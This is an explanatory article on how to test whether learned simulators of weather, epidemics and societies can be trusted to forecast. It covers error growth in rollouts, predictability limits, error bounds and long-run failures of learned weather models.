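# Can learned simulators of complex systems be trusted to forecast? How to test them on weather, populations and societies

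## What a learned simulator is, and what it means to trust its forecasts

A learned simulator is a computer model that forecasts a system by imitating how it changes, one short step at a time. Its makers fit the model to past records, such as decades of weather or case counts from many epidemics, until it can predict the next entry from the ones before, rather than writing down the laws the system obeys. To forecast further ahead, they feed each prediction back in as the new starting point and run the model again. Researchers have built learned simulators of the atmosphere, epidemics and public opinion. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right. Epidemic forecasters wait weeks for counts that may themselves be wrong, and opinion forecasters often have no agreed measurement to check their forecasts against.

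Computer scientists often call a learned simulator a world model. The idea that people carry a small model of the world in their heads goes back at least to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) popularised the phrase in *World Models*. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game closely enough that they could train a second, much smaller network inside the imitation. People now use the phrase more loosely. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 400 works in *Agentic World Modeling* and noted that a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its frames look, while someone training an agent asks whether the agent does better. A narrower definition is useful for forecasting. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), another survey, defines a learned simulator as a world model with "a repeatable rollout interface", meaning that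 a user can set a starting point and run it forward as often as they like.

### State, step and rollout

The *state* of a system is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, as far as the model represents it. Write x(t) for the state at time t. The model is a function f that takes in this state and returns the state one time step, Δt, later:

x(t+Δt) = f(x(t))

A *rollout* applies f repeatedly. The forecast three steps ahead is f(f(f(x(t)))), which uses no real-world data after x(t).

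In an invented flu outbreak at a boarding school of 1,000 pupils, the state is two numbers, the susceptible and the infected. Everyone else has recovered. Each week, the new infections equal susceptible × infected ÷ 1,000, and half of those already infected recover. The school starts with 900 susceptible and 100 infected. In the first week, 90 pupils fall ill and 50 recover, which leaves 810 susceptible and 140 infected. Putting those two numbers back into the rule gives 697 and 183 after the second week, and repeating the step gives 569 and 219 after the third.

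In practice nobody knows the rule. Suppose a model fitted to earlier outbreaks reproduces it almost exactly, except that its infection rate is 10% too low. Or suppose the model is perfect, but the school nurse has missed 20 of the first 100 cases.

| Week | Infected in reality | Forecast, infection rate 10% too low | Forecast, perfect model, 20 cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
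| 1 | 140 | 131 | 114 |
| 2 | 183 | 162 | 153 |
| 3 | 219 | 186 | 191 |

The faulty infection rate is a *model error*, which the model adds at each step even from a perfect start. The missed cases are an *initial-condition error*, an error in the description of the present. In this example the model error starts at zero and leaves the forecast 33 pupils short by week three, while the initial-condition error starts at 20 and grows only to 28. Someone who saw only the two final forecasts, 186 and 191, could not tell which fault had produced which. That matters because testing more pupils would fix only the initial-condition error.

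### What the state holds in weather, epidemics and societies

GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, covers the globe with a grid of 721 by 1,440 points. At each point it holds 227 numbers, mostly temperature, wind and humidity at 37 levels of the atmosphere, so one state contains 235,680,480 numbers (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022, *GraphCast*). Each step is six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes forty steps. The model takes the two latest states as input, but the formula still holds if "state" is defined to include both.

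The simplest state for an epidemic is the counts of susceptible, infected and recovered people, as in the school. An ecologist might instead count animals by age or place. Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, also describe a finer version, a network in which each node is a person and each link a contact. Their main concern is that nobody observes the true state. Many infections cause no symptoms, reports arrive late, and people misreport what they do. In a national study they cite from Kenya, 12% of people reported not wearing masks, but direct observation put the figure near 90%, a larger error than weather forecasters face in measuring today's temperature.

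Researchers do not agree on what the state of a society should be. One approach is to simulate each person individually. In *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026), each simulated person is a language model with a one-sentence persona, a previous opinion (1 for agree, −1 for disagree), a previous public message, and a list of trusted or distrusted neighbours. At each step, the model generates that person's next opinion and a message of at most 25 words. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) describes a similar design in which each agent reads up to ten of its neighbours' posts before writing its own.

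*Building Social World Models with Large Language Models* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models a society without simulating individuals. Its state is a yes/no question and that question's recent daily prices on a prediction market, where people bet on events and the price is roughly a probability. The prices reflect the beliefs of traders rather than the public, so they are a narrow measure of what a society believes. But they are real data, and each forecast can be checked against the next day's price. By contrast, the simulated people in the two network studies start from opinions that the experimenters assigned, and matching those to an actual public is a separate task.

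### Written equations, and forecasts that skip the path

The established alternative in weather is a *physics-based model*, in which people write down the equations of the atmosphere and a supercomputer solves them. This is also a rollout and has both kinds of error, but its f comes from those equations instead of being learned from data. Lam and colleagues point out that such a model gets better when experts improve it or computers become more powerful, but a larger archive of past weather does not improve it by itself. A learned simulator uses that archive directly, but it is not fully independent of the physics. GraphCast, for example, learned from ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Epidemiology also has written equations, like those that govern the invented school.

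A forecaster can also predict a later state directly, without simulating the steps in between. For example, if the number of infected in past school outbreaks after three weeks was about 2.2 times the number at the start, the forecaster could multiply the current number by 2.2. Errors then can't build up from step to step. The evidence on which approach does better is mixed. *Symmetric Composition of Anisotropic Operators for Global Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Climate Forecasting* (2026) compares two versions of one weather model on two-week averages, and direct prediction beats the rollout on every variable, both for weeks three and four and for weeks five and six. *Prithvi-Precip* (2026) reports the reverse for rain and snow over the first few days. The rollout version was better on every measure except bias, where the result depended on lead time. A broad review, *Forecasting* (2020), calls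 the choice "an empirical question", which still seems right.

Direct forecasting at long range suffers from a shortage of training examples, because forty years of weather contain few independent seasons. In *Long-Range Distillation*, Martin, Brenowitz and colleagues (2025) used a learned simulator to generate roughly 15,000 years of artificial weather, then trained a direct forecaster on it. After some adjustment to real data, its forecasts several weeks ahead were competitive with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). So a simulator may benefit even users who don't need to know the weather between the start and the forecast date, and it is necessary for anyone who wants to change something partway through.

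### Ensembles and baselines

Since nobody knows the present exactly, forecasters usually run the model many times. An *ensemble* is a set of forecasts, called members, of the same moment, meant to cover the plausible outcomes. If the nurse's count could be off by 20 either way, rollouts of the perfect model from 80 to 120 infected pupils give anything from 191 to 242 in week three. The *spread* is how far the members differ, and it gives a first estimate of the forecast's uncertainty. It reflects only the sources of uncertainty that the forecasters included. If every member uses the faulty infection rate, they are all biased in the same direction and may still agree closely.

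A *baseline* is a simple forecast to beat. Two common ones are "no change" (persistence) and the usual value for the date (climatology). In the school, "no change" forecasts 100 infected in week three and misses by 119, so even the two flawed forecasts look good beside it. Other baselines are harder to beat. A market price already reflects much of what traders know. Yu and colleagues built "no change" into their model as the forecast for any day without a relevant event. *Skill* means improvement over a stated baseline. An accuracy figure means little without one, because even a forecast that Oslo will be warmer in July than in January is right every year.

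### Four things a user may want

Some users want a single predicted number for a given date or week. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) gives the example of 25 cases of dengue haemorrhagic fever in Singapore in one particular week. A hospital deciding whether to open another ward instead needs the probability that cases will pass some threshold. The best single guess can be a poor basis for estimating that probability. Lam and colleagues found that training GraphCast over more steps lowered its error at long lead times but also blurred its maps, because a smooth average keeps the expected error low when the details are uncertain.

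Someone planning a sea wall might only need to know how often big storms come, not when. Testing a simulator's long-run statistics is different from testing its forecasts for particular dates. The Deep Learning Earth System Model, the simulator Martin and colleagues used, has run stably for 1,000 simulated years in earlier work, with realistic statistics for tropical cyclones and the Indian monsoon. But it has only eight atmospheric variables and one ocean variable, which may limit its skill on a given day. In their experiments, small changes to its starting state also appeared to grow too slowly. If so, an ensemble made by varying that state would have too little spread, and its probabilities would be overconfident, even if the simulator's long-run climate was realistic.

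The last use is answering "what if we act?", where a good forecasting record helps least. Memon and colleagues write that "forecast skill is not the same as policy usefulness." A model can extrapolate case counts well for two weeks without sensibly representing the effect of closing schools. Projections of this kind are also harder to check. Howerton and Lessler (2025), in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*, imagine an airline that projects its earnings if travel grows by 2% and if it grows by 5%. Travel then grows by 3%. The gap between either projection and the result reflects both the model's error and the difference between assumed and actual growth, and the two can cancel, making a wrong model look right.

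The clearest demonstration that a model can be reliable for one use but not another comes from planetary orbits. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a neural network on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling a sun. It predicted positions almost perfectly (an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect) and easily beat two baselines, the latest position and the average position over the orbit. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. The forces it gave implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. The model is excellent for predicting where a planet will be next month, but unsuitable for predicting what would happen if the sun lost half its mass, because that requires the correct forces.

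Using a simulator to choose actions adds a further danger, because anyone searching for the best action is also unintentionally searching for places where the model is wrong. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a player to dodge fireballs entirely inside their learned copy of a game. With the copy's randomness turned almost off, the player survived an average of 2,086 time steps in the copy, because the monsters there failed to shoot. It survived only 193 in the real game, compared with 210 for random play. A player trained with more randomness survived 918 steps in the copy and 1,092 in the real game, so training in a simulator can work. But the scores in the copy were no guide to which player would do better in the real game.

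### Convincing pictures

Some learned simulators produce video, and a realistic video is not evidence of accuracy, however persuasive it is. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?*, filmed real events such as falling dominoes and asked video models to continue the clips. The best model scored 29.5%, where 100% is the agreement between two real takes of the same event. How realistic a model's videos looked was unrelated to its score.

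Models have improved since, but a newer test shows the same gap. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured whether generated videos obey specific physical relations, such as a dropped ball falling a distance proportional to the square of the time. The best of eight models scored 57.76 out of 100. Every free-fall video passed the check for visual continuity, but the average score on the free-fall task was 26.61. The measuring method does not seem to be at fault, since artificial videos with correct physics averaged 97.53. Judging by eye would hardly have settled the question, because people who rated the videos for physical correctness agreed on how to rank only 56.6% of pairs.

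We should be equally suspicious of a smooth weather map and a fluent argument between simulated voters. Both show that the output resembles the training data, but a wrong forecast can resemble it too.

### Trust as a claim with limits

Trusting a simulator is best understood as judging it adequate for a purpose, meaning that in a given type of use it is very likely to achieve a given goal. The philosopher Wendy Parker defends this view in *Model Evaluation* (2020). She argues that it is a mistake to try to confirm a model as such, because most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, and users who hear that a model is "confirmed" go on to believe results that nobody has tested. Her example is a model of storm surge, the rise of the sea along a coast when a hurricane is near. The goal is to predict whether the water at certain places will pass a hazardous level within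 48 hours. The type of use includes who runs the model (forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center), how they run it, and a climate like today's. If any of these changes, the model may no longer be adequate and has to be evaluated again.

Trusting a forecast in this sense means accepting a claim about a particular quantity, up to a particular lead time, under stated conditions and against a stated baseline. Lam and colleagues showed that on the weather of 2018, out to ten days, GraphCast had smaller errors than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90.3% of 1,380 combinations of variable, height and lead time. That is much closer to such a claim than "GraphCast is accurate". The physics-based model did better mostly in the stratosphere. The comparison left out rain because the reanalysis that would have served as the truth has known biases in its rainfall. GraphCast still forecasts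 rainfall at every grid point, in the same format as temperature.

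## Estimating how far ahead the system can be predicted at all

Any claim about a forecast holds only up to some lead time, and that limit depends partly on the system, not just the simulator. Some systems magnify small differences in their starting state so quickly that even a perfect model, started from the best available measurements, soon does no better than predicting the usual value for the date. A buyer who knows roughly when this happens can reject products that claim to forecast further ahead without testing them.

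### Errors that double at every step

*Simple Mathematical Models with Very Complicated Dynamics* (May, 1976) discusses the standard example, an insect population that breeds once a year and follows the rule x → ax(1−x). Here x is this year's population, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a sets how fast a small population grows. If a is between 1 and 3, the population settles at a fixed level and any error in the first count dies away, so the distant future is easy to forecast. A chaotic range begins at about a = 3.57, where the population can fluctuate for ever without repeating itself. The range ends at a = 4, where the rule is x → 4x(1−x).

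Suppose the true population starts at 0.3, and an ecologist with a perfect copy of the rule measures it as 0.300001.

| Step | True population | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300000 | 0.300001 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 0.0879 | 0.0879 | 0.00002 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 | 0.0005 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.026 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 | 0.909 |

The forecast is accurate for ten steps but worthless by the twentieth. Each step multiplies a small error by 4(1−2x), ignoring the sign. That factor is 1.6 at the first step, 2.7 at the second and 0.3 at the third, so the error sometimes shrinks, but over a long run it doubles per step on average. An initial error of 0.000001 therefore reaches about 0.1 after 17 steps. Measuring the starting value 1,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024.

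The *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ, is the average rate at which a tiny error grows, measured on a logarithmic scale. If δ₀ is the starting error, the error at time t is roughly

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

For this map λ is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69 per step. A positive exponent means chaos, and a negative one means that errors shrink. Turning the formula round gives the time T until the error reaches the largest size Δ that the user can tolerate:

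T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

How far ahead this population can be forecast depends on the logarithm of the starting error, so making that error a thousand times smaller adds only ten steps. Each further thousandfold reduction adds another ten, so in principle someone could forecast the population as far ahead as they liked.

May noted that equations of this kind also appear in models of epidemics and the spread of rumours, but that doesn't make every epidemic chaotic. In the invented school outbreak, an initial error of 20 missed cases grew to only 28 cases in three weeks.

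Chance can limit prediction much more tightly than chaos. Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues (2015), in *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, simulated a population model closely related to May's in its chaotic range. The correlation between forecast and truth fell almost to zero within 30 generations. When they added random variation in individual births and deaths, the correlation fell far sooner, however well the forecaster knew the starting population and the growth rate. They also found that when the growth rate was poorly known, the limit was short however accurate the first count was.

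### Why better measurement buys less and less time

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed in 1963 that a system whose behaviour never exactly repeats must be unstable in this way. The weather never exactly repeats, so weather forecasts must eventually fail. As Lorenz (1975) noted, the theory doesn't tell us how quickly they get worse.

The two-week limit on weather prediction, often credited to Lorenz, came from a 1966 report led by another meteorologist, Jule Charney. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, researchers estimated that errors doubled every five days in an early computer model of the global atmosphere, and extrapolated the limit from that rate. At that rate, an error grows only about sevenfold in two weeks. If errors of every size doubled every five days, halving the starting error would always extend the forecast by another five days, and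 the two-week limit would only reflect how accurate instruments were in the 1960s.

Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, gave a reason to expect a firmer barrier. The atmosphere contains motions of many sizes, and the small ones change fastest. A gust lasts seconds, while a storm system lasts days. An error in the smallest eddies soon spoils those eddies, then the next size up, and so on until it reaches the storm systems. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, set this out as a sum. Each stage takes about as long as eddies of that size take to turn over, and in the standard theory of turbulence, halving the size of an eddy cuts that time to about 63%. If the largest systems take a time T₀, the total is

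T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + …) ≈ 2.7 T₀

The total stays finite no matter how many stages there are. As an invented example, suppose the largest systems are 4,000 km across and take five days.

| Size of the systems in which the starting error sits | Time until the largest systems are wrong |
|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 5.0 days |
| 500 km | 11.4 days |
| 62 km | 13.0 days |
| 4 km | 13.4 days |
| Vanishingly small | 13.5 days |

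Going from 500 km to 62 km adds about a day and a half to the forecast range. Going from 62 km to 4 km adds less than half a day, and perfecting everything smaller than that adds about two hours. The total is about two weeks because of the choice of five days, so it is not evidence for the real figure. In May's population, by contrast, every improvement of the same proportion adds the same amount of time. Lorenz concluded that two nearly identical states of the atmosphere would, within a fixed time, become as different as two states picked at random, however small the first difference was.

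This barrier is the stronger meaning of "butterfly effect". In everyday use, the phrase means only ordinary chaos, as in May's population. The flapping of an actual butterfly may make no difference at all. In a simplified model of turbulence, Valadão and colleagues found that a disturbance small enough for viscosity to damp could first shrink by several orders of magnitude, and could become so weak that the random motion of molecules would swamp it.

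Lorenz's argument is better supported than the model he used to make it. The main objection to the model, according to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, is that its equation describes two-dimensional flow, but the results Lorenz emphasised are for a distribution of energy across scales usually associated with three-dimensional turbulence. The model also leaves out rising moist air, as in thunderstorms, which *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet* (2025) describes as crucial to the rapid growth of small errors.

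Large-scale errors may limit today's forecasts more than errors at the smallest scales do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) looked at ensemble forecasts of two winter storms and found that the starting errors were largest at the largest scales. Regional forecasts may often fail because of those errors, which better observations could reduce, well before Lorenz's barrier matters.

### Thirty-day forecasts made with hindsight

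More realistic simulations have extended the limit slightly. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) cites one in which forecasts outside the tropics stayed skilful for about 15 days when today's starting errors were cut tenfold. In others, with models detailed enough to represent thunderstorms, errors levelled off after 17 days outside the tropics and after more than 20 days within them.

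Their own experiment challenges the limit. They searched for the starting states from which a coarse version of GraphCast would have forecast best. They began with ERA5's description of a given moment, ran the forecast, and compared it with what ERA5 recorded over the following days. They calculated how changing each starting number would affect the error, adjusted all the numbers to reduce it, and repeated this over longer and longer windows. They did this for 732 moments, two a day throughout 2020, none of which were in GraphCast's training data.

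The altered starts cut the ten-day error by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the moments, Vonich and Hakim extended the search to 32 days. Those forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns had useful skill, by a common standard, for 27.5 days, and were still statistically distinguishable from ordinary forecasts at 33 days. The alterations were about as large as the usual errors in descriptions of the atmosphere, so a forecaster at the time could hardly have ruled out these starts.

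A forecaster could not have found these starting conditions, because the search used weather data from the days being forecast, and those data do not exist yet when a forecast is issued. The experiment shows that such starting conditions exist, but Vonich and Hakim say that nobody yet knows how to identify them in real time.

The altered start found by the search might be closer to the true atmosphere, or it might be wrong in a way that cancels GraphCast's own faults. The school outbreak shows how easily such cancellation can happen. The model with an infection rate 10% too low forecasts 186 infected in week three, when the truth is 219. Someone who knew the answer could "correct" the start from 100 infected to 134, and the faulty model would then forecast exactly 219. Putting this badly wrong start into the perfect model would reveal the error, because that model would forecast 255.

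Vonich and Hakim ran the equivalent test by giving the starting conditions that worked best for GraphCast to Pangu-Weather, a learned weather model with a different design. Pangu-Weather's error fell by at most 21%, on day four, when GraphCast's fell by 62%. Much of the improvement was evidently specific to GraphCast, though part of the gap may have other causes. For instance, Pangu-Weather takes in the weather at one moment rather than two, so it received only half of the altered information.

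How far this undermines Lorenz depends on whether the search corrected errors in the starting conditions. GraphCast does not reproduce the rapid growth of the smallest errors, so its behaviour alone cannot show that the atmosphere lacks such growth. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this gap to the coarse data used to train learned weather models. Vonich and Hakim reply that they checked their forecasts against real weather, not against GraphCast's own output. They argue that if some starting conditions lead to a good 30-day forecast of the real large-scale weather, the atmosphere must be at least that predictable, and small errors may affect the large scales only weakly. That argument fails if the search used the millions of adjustable numbers in the starting conditions just to fit one particular month. Vonich and Hakim point out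 that the starting conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days they had to match, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because neighbouring points on a weather map carry largely the same information.

In November, Vonich and Hakim addressed this doubt themselves in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026). For 36 dates in 2017, they let the search alter GraphCast's internal settings as well as the initial conditions. Altering only the model reduced the error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% from altering only the initial conditions. Because either change can produce the improvement once the outcome is known, a good fit does not show whether the original error came from the model or the initial conditions.

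They then let the search keep a change to the starting conditions only if it improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. If a change helped GraphCast alone, the search could adjust only GraphCast's settings. Without this rule, the altered starting conditions cut GraphCast's error by 79% and Pangu-Weather's by 14%. With it, they cut the errors by 31% and 21%. The average gap between the two models narrowed from 64% to 10%, mostly because GraphCast gained less.

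The surviving 21% is the more believable part of the improvement, but it isn't independent evidence, because the changes to keep were chosen by checking Pangu-Weather's own results against later data. Testing the changes on a third model would be fairer. Vonich and Hakim now write that they are less certain the 30-day forecasts point to a longer limit, since they cannot separate genuine correction from overfitting to one stretch of weather. For now, someone buying a weather simulator should plan on about two weeks of day-by-day forecasts, and ask anyone who offers longer ones for a record of forecasts issued before the events they predicted.

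### Forecast limits that a user can compute

Ecologists have no agreed figure like the two weeks for weather, so they have had to specify how to calculate one. Petchey and colleagues define the *forecast horizon* as the lead time at which average forecast quality drops below the level that makes a forecast useful. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, call this the forecast limit. To compute it, researchers must choose what to check the forecasts against, how to measure the error, and how much error to tolerate.

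Forecasters can estimate a *potential* limit by treating the model as if it were reality. They take one run as the truth, forecast it with runs from slightly different starts, and note when those forecasts become no better than the model's long-run average. In May's population, always guessing the average of 0.5 typically misses by about 0.35. An error of 0.000001 that doubles every step reaches that size after about 18 steps, so 18 steps is the potential limit for a start measured that well. The limit for an individual forecast can differ a lot from such a figure. Wesselkamp and colleagues repeated the exercise many times for a simulated population with some randomness, and the limits averaged 16 generations with a standard deviation of 12.

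An *actual* limit, also called absolute, is based on real observations and a tolerance fixed in advance. One test applied a forest model to five tree species and accepted its forecast of tree height as long as the error stayed within one class of timber yield. The average forecast for Douglas fir exceeded that tolerance at the start. Allowing two classes extended the limit for three of the species to the end of the forecast, so the limit depends on the user's standards as much as on the forest.

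A *relative* limit is the lead time at which a forecast stops beating a baseline on real observations. Wesselkamp and colleagues compared a neural network's forecasts of soil temperature at one French station with the usual range of measurements there. The network's advantage lasted six hours on average at the surface, which is a single time step, and about 11 days in the deepest layer.

The potential limit is usually the longest, because a model forecasting its own simulations has no model error. It is still not the system's true limit. As Wesselkamp and colleagues stress, every such estimate depends on the model used, and a different model would probably give a different one.

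### Estimating a limit before buying or building

A buyer can get a rough figure without the finished simulator.

1. Choose the quantity, the baseline and the largest error that would still leave the forecast useful. Totals may be easier to forecast than their parts. In a simulated community of competing species that could evolve, Petchey and colleagues could forecast the total biomass further ahead than the abundance of one species.

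2. If a reasonable model already exists, run it twice from starts that differ by a realistic measurement error, which Lorenz (1982) described as common practice. Note when the gap passes the tolerance, and average over many starting dates. Then make the starting difference ten times smaller and repeat. If each tenfold improvement buys the same extra time, better measurement will keep paying. If the gains shrink, the system may have a barrier like the one Lorenz proposed for the atmosphere. A model that leaves out fast, small-scale processes can make the limit look too long.

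3. If nobody knows the equations, search the record for *analogues*, pairs of past moments that look alike, and measure how quickly they drift apart. Lorenz introduced this idea in the 1960s, and *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) returns to it. Sort the pairs by the size of the gap, time how long each size takes to double, and add up the doubling times between the measurement error and the tolerance. For example, if an error of 5% doubles in one week, 10% in two weeks and 20% in three, a tolerance of 40% gives a limit of six weeks. Don't apply the doubling time of poor matches to small errors, which may grow much faster. The method suits systems that a few numbers describe well. For the whole atmosphere, one estimate that Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite puts the necessary record at 10³⁰ years, and in a society, where even a song's success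 may turn on early luck, close matches may not exist.

4. Fit a simple forecasting model to the earlier part of the record and test it on the later part. Researchers kept a plankton community from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank for about eight years and sampled it 690 times. A neural network forecast it well only in the short term, and the community was predictable for just 15 to 30 days. A test like this gives a limit that someone can already reach. A better model might reach further.

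5. Compare these limits with the lead time that the decision needs. If a simple model already reaches it, an expensive simulator has to earn its price some other way. If the need lies beyond the simple model's limit but within the one from paired runs or analogues, a better simulator or better measurements might help. If it lies well beyond both, ask how often the event happens rather than when it will happen next.

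## Measuring how the simulator's own errors grow over a long run

Many learned simulators fail well before the system itself stops being predictable. Each step adds a small error, and the next step starts from that inaccurate state. The growth rate of the total error depends on both the model and the system, and anyone who can run the model can measure it.

### A bound on the total error

Suppose a model's forecast of the next step is never off by more than ε, and one step never stretches the gap between two states by more than a factor L. If a rollout is already wrong by some amount, the next step multiplies that error by at most L and adds at most ε. From a perfect start, the error is at most ε after one step, ε + Lε after two and, after n steps,

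ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) = ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

If L is exactly 1, the sum is nε. With ε = 0.01 and n = 20, the bound depends heavily on L.

| Stretch per step, L | Largest possible error after 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 1.2 | 1.87 |

When L is 0.9, old errors fade fast enough that the bound on the total error stays below 0.1, however long the run. When L is 1.2, the bound passes 1 at step 17 and then doubles about every four steps.

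Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this bound that also covers systems with randomness. L can be the stretching factor of the model or of the real system, whichever is smaller. The proof for the model's factor uses the model's errors on states the real system visits, which an ordinary one-step test measures. The proof for the real system's factor uses errors on states the model itself has produced, which an ordinary test leaves out.

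The bound is often far too high because L describes the worst case. In May's insect population, one step can multiply a gap by at most four but doubles it on average. Over ten steps, a tiny error typically grows about a thousandfold, while the bound is about a millionfold. Errors in different directions also partly cancel. With L = 1, twenty independent errors of about 0.01 typically add up to 0.045, and they reach 0.2 only if they are all in the same direction. A small consistent bias can therefore produce a larger total error than bigger random errors.

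Errors can cancel in one quantity while persisting in another. This happens in the school outbreak if the model with an infection rate 10% too low runs for longer.

| Week | Infected in reality | Infected in forecast | Susceptible in reality | Susceptible in forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 183 | 162 | 697 | 722 |
| 4 | 235 | 197 | 444 | 514 |
| 6 | 186 | 167 | 265 | 351 |
| 8 | 102 | 104 | 185 | 262 |

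By week eight the forecast infected count is almost right, because the forecast outbreak peaked lower than the real one and is fading more slowly. But the model has 77 too many pupils who have never caught flu, so checking only the infected count that week would make it look much more accurate than it is.

### When the state is a network

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the bound for simulators whose state is a network, such as people and the contacts between them. Its L is larger for more densely connected networks, with an estimated factor of about 9 per step for 50 nodes in a chain and about 225 for 50 nodes all linked to each other. Yet after 32 steps, the fully linked network had the smallest median error of the seven types tested, and the chain had the largest. Song and Cai argue that the factor predicts how fast errors grow rather than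 how large they end up. But between steps 4 and 32 the median errors hardly grew in any of the networks, and in some they shrank, so a large theoretical factor is poor evidence that a simulator will fail.

Their results for networks whose links change are more useful. If a model predicts both nodes and links, errors in each distort the next forecast of the other. As an invented example, suppose each kind of error would shrink to 90% of its size per step by itself, but a fifth of each is also added to the other. Together the errors grow by 10% per step, so the combined model can be unstable even when its node and link forecasts are each stable separately.

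Song and Cai trained some models on networks with fixed links and others on networks with changing links, then tested both on networks with changing links. Training on changing links cut the 32-step error elevenfold on average and gave a lower error in all 36 comparisons. Some improvement was expected, but its size is a reason to be wary of epidemic forecasts that assume people's contacts stay fixed.

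### Trained on real states, run on its own

The bound treats ε as fixed, but the error per step often rises during a run. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) described the cause in models that generate sequences, such as sentences. These models are trained to predict each item from the true previous ones, a practice known as teacher forcing, but in use they must predict from their own earlier outputs. A weather model trained this way has only had real weather maps as input. If its first forecast is slightly smoother than any real map, its second step starts from an input unlike any in its training data, so its error is likely to be larger.

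A model can therefore score well on single steps and badly on rollouts. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, tested this on a published model of a four-legged robot. The state is 45 numbers, mostly joint angles, speeds and torques, and each step is a fiftieth of a second. Singh trained some copies to predict a single step and others on their own eight-step rollouts, using ten simulated recordings and holding each one out once. The copies trained on single steps were more accurate at one step, but after 368 steps, about seven seconds, the copies trained on rollouts were more accurate on all ten recordings.

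Singh also deleted 30% of the weights of trained models, a common way to shrink them. One step ahead, the models kept 90% of their advantage over a "no change" forecast, but two seconds ahead they kept only 39%. A developer who had checked only one step ahead would have chosen the worse training method and thought the deletion nearly harmless. The recordings cover one gait on flat ground, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems.

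### What failure looks like

In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight learned weather models for two simulated years. Most were built for forecasts of up to about 15 days, so the test is harsh, but it reveals failures that are too small to notice in a short run.

The most obvious failure is *blow-up*, in which values grow exponentially until they are physically impossible. Temperature near the ground blew up within ten days in two of the models. GraphCast lasted about a year, but within weeks it was adding too much fine detail to some variables. One variable can fail long before the others. In AIFS, ECMWF's learned model, a standard measure of large-scale pressure patterns blew up after 21 days, while most other variables lasted more than a year.

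*Drift of the mean* is easier to miss. Learned weather models do not balance mass, heat and moisture exactly, and small imbalances can build up over a long run. Pangu-Weather never blew up, but its ground-level temperatures lost their seasonal cycle after about four months. Its forecast eventually stopped changing, probably because the model takes no date as input.

Blurring a forecast lowers its mean squared error, the usual error score. Suppose a quantity varies around its average with variance σ². A forecast that always gives the average has a mean squared error of σ². A sharp, realistic forecast that is no longer correlated with the real weather has an error of 2σ², because its own variation adds to that of the weather. This is why GraphCast's maps became blurrier when its developers trained it over more steps.

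The hardest failure to see is a *plausible but wrong path*. Lehmann and colleagues started Aurora, a Microsoft model, from a picture of a cat, and it still produced realistic weather. When they gave it the weather of 1 January 2024 labelled as 1 June, the forecast moved to June-like conditions within days. Aurora was one of the most stable models in the test, and its seasons stayed close to the real ones for two years. It did this partly by following the calendar, so its stability is little evidence of how long the starting weather continues to shape the forecast.

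### A walker that does not notice a slippery floor

A path can also be wrong because the model continues a pattern of motion without representing the forces behind it. Schäfer, Moller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* that this is common in long rollouts. A kinematic description of motion includes only position and speed, while a dynamic one also includes causes such as mass and friction.

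Schäfer and colleagues tested DreamerV3, a learned simulator, on a simulated two-legged walker, varying the friction of the floor over 13 levels. On the most slippery floors, the walker's gait collapsed and its score fell from about 650 to about 200. At each level, the model received the first five observations of a walk and then predicted 64 steps, or 1.6 seconds. The researchers measured how far each step departed from motion at constant speed. These departures grew as friction fell in the physics engine, which served as reality, but did not change detectably in the model's predicted walks.

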